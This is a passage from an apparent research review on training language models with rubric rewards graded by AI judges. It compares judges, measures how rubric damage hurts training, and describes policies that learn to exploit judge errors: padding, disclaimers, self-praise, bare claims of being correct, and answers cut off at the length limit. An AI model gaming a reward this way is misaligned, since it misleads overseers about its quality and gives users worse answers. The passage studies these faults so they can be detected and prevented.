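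A copier who stopped the GPT-4o-mini run at its best checkpoint would get about 75% of the best gain from the stronger judge. Knowing when to stop is hard because GPT-4o-mini's own reward kept rising almost to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those same answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

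### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the judge and the panel and wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences, and the cases fell into three groups of similar size. The table illustrates the groups with examples from the bicarbonate question.

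| Error | Share | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The answer names a dose of 150 mEq but not the four-hour period |
| The judge treats something unstated as if the answer had said it | 34.6% | The answer gives only part of the dose at first, and the judge supplies the reason |
| The judge accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | The answer mentions side effects of bicarbonate but not the danger of rapid overcorrection |

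GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and changed little during training. The stronger judge seems to have the same weaknesses as the weaker one but to show them less often.

The first kind of error occurs even though the judge prompt forbids it. Someone who recovers the prompt along with the rubric gets the rule, but still needs a judge that follows it consistently.

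These errors also suggest that a rubric would be easier to use with a different judge if each criterion had only one part and stated the exact claim it requires. The judge would then have less to overlook or fill in. Rubrics written in roughly this way produced the strongest evidence that the judge may not matter much.

### Smaller judges that did nearly as well

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter policy on 8,000 instruction-following prompts, then repeated the training with two other judges. The table shows the results on ArenaHard, a two-part set of difficult user requests, and PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal work.

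| Training judge | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 | 3.1 |

Qwen3-32B was at least as useful as a judge seven times its size, and the commercial model was slightly less useful than either. The gaps between judges were small in points, but training also produced only small gains, so the gaps were not small by comparison.

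Zhang and colleagues credit the way they wrote the rubrics. A judge has to know the science to apply a criterion that requires an accurate explanation of why water expands when it freezes. If the criterion instead requires the answer to mention hydrogen bonding, the judge only has to look for that. Their pipeline is designed to produce the second type. Four judges had an average kappa of 0.72 with a reference judge on such criteria. The average was 0.61 on criteria that needed outside knowledge, but there were only 59 of those.

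They also made the prompts more specific and kept only those for which the starting policy met 20% to 50% of the criteria. Rewards therefore varied between answers, so a judge that tends to saturate would probably do less damage on these prompts.

The judges made different errors. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, Qwen3-235B made 16 false positives and one false negative, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one false positive and 18 false negatives. Qwen was the more lenient judge and Claude the stricter one, but they trained similar policies. This fits the theory for errors that don't depend on features of the answer, where only $t-f$ decides the direction of training. Claude also favoured longer answers, and the policy it trained reached the output limit more often, which may be why that policy scored a little lower.

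These runs lasted only 60 steps, or at most one pass through the prompts. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge also looked harmless early in the long medical run. The *QUBRIC* results therefore support using a smaller judge for a short run, but do not show what would happen over five passes.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the judge's ability mattered up to a certain level and hardly at all beyond it. Their method shows the policy some of the criteria early in training and gradually withdraws them. They compared five judges' verdicts with expert labels on 940 criteria, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with each one.

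| Training judge | Kappa with experts | HealthBench, 500 conversations | LLMEval-Med | Share of best HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 23.4 | 48.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 | 100% |

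The weakest judge was the same model as the untrained policy, and training with it still produced two thirds of the best gain. Using a judge larger than Qwen3-32B increased the gain very little. Someone who copied these rubrics could have used a judge that runs on a single server and still got nearly all of the gain.

Agreement with experts did not predict the result well. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had the same kappa, but their policies were 7.7 points apart. Kappa treats false positives and false negatives alike, but they can affect training differently. Qwen3-30B-A3B was by far the most lenient judge in the fixed-answer test of Mahmoud and colleagues, so leniency may explain the gap, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-30B-A3B cut the grading time per step from 60 seconds to 18. Zhou and colleagues call the loss in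 quality slight, but it was 7.5 points out of a gain of 33.

The first version of *Rubrics as Rewards* has a similar comparison in an appendix. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with four judges, both with and without a rubric.

| Training judge | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.279 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.262 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.267 | 0.220 |

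Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics make the result depend less on the size of the judge. The evidence is weak, since the range between judges shrank only from 0.034 to 0.029. With a rubric, the 7-billion-parameter judge did better than the two larger Qwen models, which suggests that differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be random. The rubric's benefit to the smallest judge, 0.047, is clearer.

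### Why GPT-OSS-120B did well in some studies and badly in another

GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study and tied for first place in Zhou and colleagues' study. It came third in the five-judge study. On the subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, where Liu and colleagues capped every answer at 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266.

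The token limit explains much of this. The policy reached it in 97% of its answers, compared with about 4% for the untrained model, and an answer that is cut off can lose the warnings and advice that often come last. With a limit of 8,192 tokens on the full set, the same policy scored 0.322, well above the untrained model.

However, training answers had the same 1,024-token limit, so the judge was probably rating many cut-off answers, and its ratings still led the policy to write more of them. Answers cut at that length scored worse on HealthBench's rubrics than the untrained model's. The reward must have favoured something other than quality, most likely length. Reaching the limit didn't always do so much harm, since DeepSeek's policy reached it in 76% of its answers and scored 0.317.

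The output format may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues asked for one rating of the whole answer, with no explanation, while Mahmoud and colleagues asked for an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. A judge's general bias toward long answers can affect an overall rating more easily than a verdict on whether the answer names a dose. The earlier experiments in which ratings trained better policies don't contradict this, because they used a separate rating for each criterion.

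Reasoning effort is another possible cause. GPT-OSS-120B is designed to reason before it answers, but Liu and colleagues ran all their judges with reasoning turned off or set low. That could lower its performance more than GPT-4o-mini's, since GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason first anyway. But more reasoning made no difference to the commercial judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested.

The training settings differed as well. Mahmoud and colleagues allowed 2,000 tokens and used a small KL penalty. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty and started from a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. No one has changed these settings one at a time with this judge, so how much each contributed is unknown.

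A copier can at least reduce the harm from overlong answers with a length penalty. When Liu and colleagues added one to training with GPT-4o-mini, the share of answers reaching the length limit fell from 43% to 0.2%, and the score on the subset rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

GPT-4o-mini's results differ in the opposite direction. It was the weak judge in one study, but the policy trained with it got the top score in the five-judge study. Training length is a likely reason, because the five-judge study ran for 100 steps and may have ended before the policy learned to exploit the judge's leniency. GPT-4o-mini also graded the policy trained with it, and that policy lost first place when another model did the grading.

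### How reliable the comparisons are

Most of these results come from one training run per judge. Mahmoud and colleagues say they couldn't afford more, and Liu and colleagues report several runs only for GPQA. The published confidence intervals on HealthBench, about 0.01 either way, account for the choice of test conversations but not for the randomness of training. Zhou and colleagues did three runs with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and the HealthBench scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the 7.5-point gap between that judge and Qwen3-30B-A3B is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps in *QUBRIC* and in the appendix of *Rubrics as Rewards* could be.

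The policies in the judge comparisons had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. A more capable policy might learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses faster, or might exploit them less because it can actually meet more of the criteria. Exploitation rose similarly at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which gives no sign of either effect, but that range is narrow.

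Language models also did almost all the grading. In two studies, a model that had served as a training judge graded the final policies. This seems to have inflated the scores of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge in the five-judge study. In *QUBRIC*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the policy it had helped train the lowest or joint lowest score on all three tests, so bias towards its own policy is less of a concern there. GPT-4.1 graded the long medical runs. It was neither a training judge nor a panel member, but OpenAI made both it and the two training judges.

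Most of the scores measure success on another rubric, not overall quality. Even the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B usually lost to the untrained model when a strong panel compared their medical answers without a rubric.

### When a weaker judge costs much

The long medical run is the clearest case of a large loss. The risk is greatest when the judge is lenient, the criteria have several parts, and training makes many passes over the same prompts. A very small judge can also hurt training, because it may miss so many real differences between answers that the policy learns less.

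Changing the judge is likely to do little harm if the new judge is at least about as capable as Qwen3-32B, gives a verdict on each criterion, and works from criteria that state the facts to look for. A short training run and a limit or penalty on response length also help. Under these conditions, the studies found little benefit from a larger or more expensive judge.

The judge also matters less when something else limits the policy. Liu and colleagues repeated three of their medical runs with LoRA, a cheaper form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. With full training, the runs judged by GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the filtered pair of Gemini and DeepSeek had scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 on the 1,000-conversation subset. With LoRA, all three scored 0.295. A copier who can only afford LoRA may therefore gain nothing from a better judge.

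## What policies learn from a judge's mistakes

Someone who copies a rubric usually trains with one judge and sees only its rewards, which can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. Some researchers have identified when this decline began by having a second judge grade the same policy at regular intervals. Others built a known fault into a judge and recorded when the policy began to exploit it.

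### When the reward rises and quality falls

*Rubric Dropout* trains Qwen3-8B for 600 steps of GRPO on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only as the reference judge.

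Both scores rose at first. The reference judge's score then peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a second run, on science questions, the reference judge's score fell by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

A judge that is equally generous to every answer can't produce these curves. If GPT-4o-mini scored every answer 40 points too high, its curve would run 40 points above the true one and turn down at the same step. Fixed error rates can't produce them either. In the earlier formula for expected reward, $E[r] = f + (t-f)S$, with $t$ and $f$ fixed and $t > f$, the reward falls whenever true satisfaction $S$ falls. If the reward rises while $S$ falls, the error rates must have changed, as they do when a policy learns to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

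The researchers acknowledge that the curves alone could also mean the reference judge became harsher on the trained policy's style. The answers make this less likely, because late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini passed 87.7% of the criteria, while the reference judge passed 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini passed 41.5% that the reference judge failed, and the reference judge passed only 2.5% that GPT-4o-mini failed. If the reference judge was right each time, GPT-4o-mini had a $t$ of 0.95 and an $f$ of 0.81, so $t-f$ was only 0.14. The earlier estimate of $t-f$ for GPT-4o-mini, on an untrained policy's answers, was 0.63. Training doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two estimates use different rubrics, policies and reference judges, and GPT-4o-mini was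 already scoring 29 points higher than the reference judge before the gap widened.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* leaves a new random share of the criteria out of the reward at every step. The training program scores all sixteen answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge fees.

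Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, and let $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$ be the answer's total lead over the group. If the program drops each criterion with probability $q$, the lead that remains, $\tilde{u}$, has

$$E[\tilde{u}] = (1-q)\,u, \qquad \text{Var}[\tilde{u}] = q(1-q)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

GRPO's normalisation removes a constant factor such as $1-q$, so randomly dropping criteria changes the noise in the reward but hardly changes the average direction of training. Suppose one answer leads by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by a tenth of a point on each of ten criteria, all with weight 1. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability 0.5, both answers keep an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The reward is therefore less reliable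 for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for a broad improvement. The researchers present this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

The table compares the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy with no criteria dropped and with about half dropped.

| Training data | Best score, none dropped | Best score, half dropped | Average over steps 400–600, none dropped | Average over steps 400–600, half dropped |
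|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the late decline. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, a copier who could stop at the best checkpoint would gain little from dropout, but finding that checkpoint requires a second judge or some other signal.

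The medical gain may also be chance, because nearly every result comes from a single run. The researchers ran only one dropout setting twice, with a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics. It averaged 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be chance.

Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Repeated requirements also make the method less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement and the program drops half of the criteria at random, it removes that requirement completely only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the average by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

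A copier can apply dropout to any rubric, with any judge, by making a small change to the reward code. But dropout doesn't change the judge's verdicts, so an error that affects most of the criteria will still lead to undeserved credit.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

It is hard to tell exactly when a policy starts to exploit a real judge, because real judges have many biases at once and no one knows an answer's true quality. Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), in which they know the bias because they added it. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge only checks whether the answer has a certain feature, and if it does, the reward goes up by a fixed bonus:

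$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy learns from $J_{\text{biased}}$, and the researchers record both scores. The unbiased score only approximates quality, since it also comes from a language model. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

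Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The rewarded features were particular words, a reassuring tone, a fixed layout and praise for the answer itself. They used two measurements to date the start of exploitation. The first is the average gap between the two scores. Each answer with the feature gains exactly 0.5, so a gap of 0.08 means 16% of all answers have it. The second is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature, found by matching text patterns. Exploitation starts at the first step where both measurements, averaged over five steps, pass their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result, to avoid depending on one choice.

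The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare in the other two for the policy to come across it. Among the six, the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. They explain the spread with an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps:

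$$OR = \frac{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{good})\,/\,\big(1-P(\text{feature}\mid\text{good})\big)}{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{poor})\,/\,\big(1-P(\text{feature}\mid\text{poor})\big)}$$

For example, if 10% of good answers and 17% of poor answers contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.54. The table's last column shows the trained policy's score on HealthBench or, for the VerInstruct runs, on the instruction-following test IFBench.

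| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Reassuring tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

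Within each dataset, the policy learned to exploit a judge's bias sooner when the feature the judge favored was more common in good answers. Ordinary training makes good answers more likely, so the features they share become more common too and the policy soon has many chances to receive the bonus, whereas a feature of poor answers becomes rarer at first.

The odds ratio can't be the whole explanation, however. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the fixed layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the particular words on HealthBench, but the policy exploited it about 190 steps later. This may be partly because the layout is difficult to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time.

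The bias towards self-praise took longest to find and did the most damage, so a run with no sign of trouble after 400 steps isn't necessarily safe. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4. If the judge without the added bias is the original and the biased judge is the copier's, portability is 0.35 with the bias towards particular words, 0.09 with a reassuring tone and −1.46 with self-praise. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that rewarding a feature of bad answers makes a policy worse. However, a bonus of half the scale is probably larger than most real biases, so the size of the damage may not carry over to ordinary judges.

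Exploitation also leaves traces in the training logs. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the six runs, but withheld the separate scores and the added bias. By comparing early answers with later ones, the better version of the agent estimated when exploitation began to within 16 steps in five runs and 82 in the sixth, for about five cents a run. Simpler monitors that read each answer in isolation missed half of the cases. Someone who copies a rubric could try this without a second rubric judge, but the test included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

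### Predicting which fault a policy will find first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict exploitation before training. Their judges don't use rubrics. They compare an answer to a maths problem with the known solution and return right or wrong. Some of them accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as a bare claim to be correct. For each of 14 kinds of non-answer, Lyu and colleagues calculated the exposure:

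$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,f$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the policy's answers of this kind, and $f$ is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such responses by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 samples matched any of the 14 kinds. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on a small number of such responses, in varying proportions. In 36 main runs with seven judges, the policy exploited its judge 12 times. The kind with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12 cases. The kind that the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6, and the kind that the policy wrote most often came first in only 2.

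A later run shows why both factors matter. The judge accepted one kind of non-answer 90% of the time and another kind 61% of the time, but the policy wrote the second kind 3.6 times as often. The first kind therefore had an exposure of 1.35 and the second an exposure of 3.33. The policy exploited the more frequent kind first, starting at step 60. Exploitation began roughly $280/\text{exposure}$ steps into training, which is about 140 steps at an exposure of 2 and 70 steps at an exposure of 4.

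Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these, an accepted non-answer is often one of the few rewarded answers in its group. With eight answers per group, of which the judge accepts a share $a$, GRPO gives each accepted one an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-a)}{8a}}$$

This is 1.87 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers, a typical rate for the hard problems, and 0.70 when it accepts 64%, a typical rate for the easy ones. A copier with a weaker policy than the developer's may therefore run a greater risk on the same prompts. The effect is probably smaller with rubrics because they give partial credit.

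The prediction covers only the first fault. In several runs, a second kind of non-answer later displaced the first, and the judge always accepted the second kind more often. The evidence comes from one small policy and from faults that the researchers already knew about. Still, someone copying a rubric could do a similar calculation for its judge before training by sampling answers from the policy, having experts label the judge's verdicts, sorting the wrongly accepted answers by kind of error and counting how often each kind occurs.

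### Why a related judge understates the damage

A second judge is less useful if it shares the training judge's errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the clearest example. It used ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge for training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Two other judges, Doubao-lite from the same family and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the trained model on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on general criteria that physicians wrote and the training rubrics didn't include, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

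| Measure and judge | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Doubao-lite | 38.1 | 55.8 |
| Coverage, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Appropriateness, Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |
| Appropriateness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |

Both judges scored the trained policy higher on coverage and lower on appropriateness, but the related judge's scores showed three times the gain and less than a third of the loss. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed the untrained model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training, that share rose to 46.2%, 44.3% and 44.1% in three separate runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro isn't ground truth either, since it agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with one another. But a third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also gave the trained policy less than half the untrained model's appropriateness score.

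In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. In the *Rubric Dropout* run, the reference judge's score rose until about step 240, but it was grading conversation-specific criteria, which are closer to what the policy was learning to satisfy. So someone who copies a rubric can miss early damage even with a good reference judge, if that judge only grades rubrics like those used in training.

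*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mostly to the weighted sum, not the judge, because easy criteria can make up for a missed essential one. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded them again. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The judge may be applying each criterion correctly here, but an answer can still score higher while omitting what the patient most needs to know. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute a similar result to rubrics that omit important faults.

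Giving credit only for whole groups of criteria, without changing the wording of any criterion, raised final appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Using a single rating for the whole rubric raised it to 36.7. Halving the maximum answer length raised it only to 27.1, so length alone didn't cause the low score. A strong KL penalty raised it to 49.3, but the policy then learned little.

These results show that aggregation matters, but they don't rule out the judge as a cause of the loss. Every rubric reward in the study came from Doubao-mini, so no run tested whether a different training judge would have prevented the loss. About 60% of the loss also remained under the best of the new aggregation rules.

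### Rubrics repaired against another judge's errors

Developers often revise a rubric when they notice a policy exploiting it. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of DR Tulu, a model that writes research reports, kept generating negative criteria during training to penalise each new exploit. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model revises the rubric between stages of training. When a report on the latest answers mentions reward hacking, the model must correct the wording that allowed it and add a penalty, with a stronger one if the exploit has appeared before. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a method meant to find and repair such weaknesses before training begins.

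Someone who copies the final rubric gets these repairs, but not the ones the developer made elsewhere. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), policies earned credit by declaring their own answers correct. The researchers regraded such answers with a judge prompt that gave no credit for these claims and required a supporting quotation for every content criterion the judge passed. The rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.40. The rubric and its weights stayed the same, so someone who copied only the rubric would still reward those claims.

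A rubric's repairs may also fail under a new judge. This is an inference, because none of these studies repaired a rubric under one judge and then trained with it under another. Suppose a policy makes two kinds of error, each in 2% of its 256 answers per step. The developer's judge wrongly accepts the first kind 60% of the time and the second 5% of the time, so their exposures (the average number of wrongly accepted answers per step) are 3.1 and 0.26. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no error with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, so suppose the developer sees only the first kind and adds a criterion against it. If the copier's judge accepts the second kind 60% of the time, its exposure rises to 3.1, and the rubric has no criterion that penalises it.

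The runs by Lyu and colleagues support two steps of this argument. First, judges differ in their faults, even when one was trained from the other. On the same hard problems, all three starting policies learned to exploit one judge, but only one learned to exploit the model that judge was trained from. The judge exploited every time was the more accurate of the two on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. Second, closing one loophole can lead the policy to another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the error that a policy had exploited first, in two repeated runs, the policy exploited a different error only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

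Some repairs, such as splitting a criterion with several parts, should still transfer to a new judge, because the two judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs made the same types of error. A penalty for a specific habit is less certain to help, because the new judge can apply it only if it detects the habit.

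## Training runs that change the rubric and keep the judge

Copiers who used a weaker judge lost as much as half of the gain from training. For comparison, several groups have measured the loss from a worse rubric by training the same policy under the same judge with different rubrics. A moderately damaged rubric reduces the gain about as much as a mediocre judge does, but a rubric with its signs reversed leaves the policy worse than it was before training.

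### Specific criteria matter more than weights

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. They tried using the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as whether the answer is concise and contains correct information. They also tried rubrics written for each prompt, with parts removed. The score for the generic criteria comes from the first version of their paper, and the other scores come from the revised version.

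| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Generic criteria | 29.0% |
| Prompt-specific, essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| Prompt-specific, without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Prompt-specific, complete | 37.2% |
| Prompt-specific, without importance labels | 38.8% |

Specific criteria probably do better because, as with *QUBRIC*, they state facts that the judge would otherwise have to supply. Some of the 8.2-point gap may come from the scoring rule, since the generic method added up equally weighted verdicts while the best specific rubrics used a single overall rating. But the choice between those two rules made a difference of only 2.1 points elsewhere in the first version.

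Someone who copies a rubric without the weights on its criteria therefore seems to lose little. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points, although just 31% of the criteria in the published medical set are labeled essential.

### Which damage a judge can absorb

Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged physicians' rubrics for 4,500 HealthBench conversations and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen3-32B as the judge. GPT-4.1 graded the results, which are averages of three runs. LLMEval-Med is a separate set of medical questions.

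| Training rubric | HealthBench, 500 conversations | Share of gain kept | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 23.4 | – | 48.0 |
| Original | 52.0 | 100% | 56.5 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 82% | 56.2 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 71% | 55.6 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2 | 69% | 54.8 |
| High and low points swapped | 8.4 | −52% | 42.6 |
| All signs reversed | 4.3 | −67% | 38.2 |

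Contradictory criteria probably do the least harm because they partly cancel out. Suppose one criterion gives three points for advising treatment today and another gives three for advising the patient to wait. Most answers in a group meet exactly one of them and gain the same three points, which GRPO subtracts. A vague criterion doesn't cancel out this way. The judge has to apply its own standard, so any general preference for long or confident answers can affect the reward.

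Permanently removing half of the criteria means the policy is never rewarded for what they covered. Rubric dropout avoids this by leaving out different criteria at each step. The losses were smaller on LLMEval-Med than on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench loss may come from a poorer match with that test's style of criteria.

A judge cannot correct for a reversed sign. When it correctly identifies that an answer recommends an ambulance, the formula subtracts points for it, so a more accurate judge would only make the wrong reward more consistent. Swapping high and low points is nearly as bad, probably because the lowest points in HealthBench are penalties, so the swap rewards faults. The policy trained with reversed signs learned to write bad answers without losing much medical knowledge, scoring 61.2% on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, compared with 61.8% before training.

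A copier can make this error by accident, because penalties are worded inconsistently across the published rubrics. The penalty in the bicarbonate rubric describes a bad answer, so its negative weight is right. A science rubric about boric acid also has a penalty of −1, but it describes a good answer, one that does not misapply a rule for ionic compounds, so the negative weight is wrong. Pitfalls carry about 16% of the total weight in the medical set under the weights Gunjal and colleagues used in training, so a copier should check the sign of each one before training.

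### When the rubric leaves something out

Missing criteria are harder to notice than wrong ones, because the judge applies every listed criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the effect of missing criteria in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the better of their two training judges. Three strong models compared the final trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

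The judges without a rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a format, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or other faults made up 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

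The bicarbonate rubric has the same imbalance. It awards up to 22 points for what an answer includes, and its only penalty is one point. An answer could earn all 22 and also falsely claim that bicarbonate raises blood potassium without losing a point.

The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. Before training, it earned 27.6% of the rubric weight for including content, and afterwards it earned 42.5%, while its score on avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

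But this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say. They followed each prompt through eight checkpoints, but never trained a policy on the same prompts with a different balance of criteria. Answers were longer when they met more of the criteria for inclusion, with a correlation of 0.53. Any two things that increase during training will correlate in this way, and a preference for length in the judge could have produced the same pattern.

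Two details make the result less clear-cut. The share of false claims did not rise as answers met more of these criteria (correlation −0.01), so the extra errors came mainly from making more claims. Under the prompt for judging without a rubric, judges also had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so a long answer loses even if its error rate is the same. Some readers would agree with that standard, but it makes the 78.4% depend partly on one judge prompt.

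The same policy declined less on HealthBench conversations, where its overall rating from judges given no rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. That can't explain these ratings, because the judges didn't see those rubrics and the policy had trained on different ones. A more likely reason is that its answers to these prompts lengthened less, to 3,444 characters.

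The closest thing to a controlled test is a run by Gunjal and colleagues, who removed the pitfalls from the rubric and saw no effect. However, a language model had predicted those pitfalls, and the test was HealthBench, which mostly rewards answers for what they include. It is still unclear whether better penalties would prevent the decline.

Using GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge instead of the weaker GPT-4o-mini reduced the decline in the overall rating by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. Across all four training runs, the rating fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. These figures seem to be based on GPT-5.4's ratings alone. The rubric may not account for all of the remaining decline, since GPT-OSS-120B also gave some undeserved credit.

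### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

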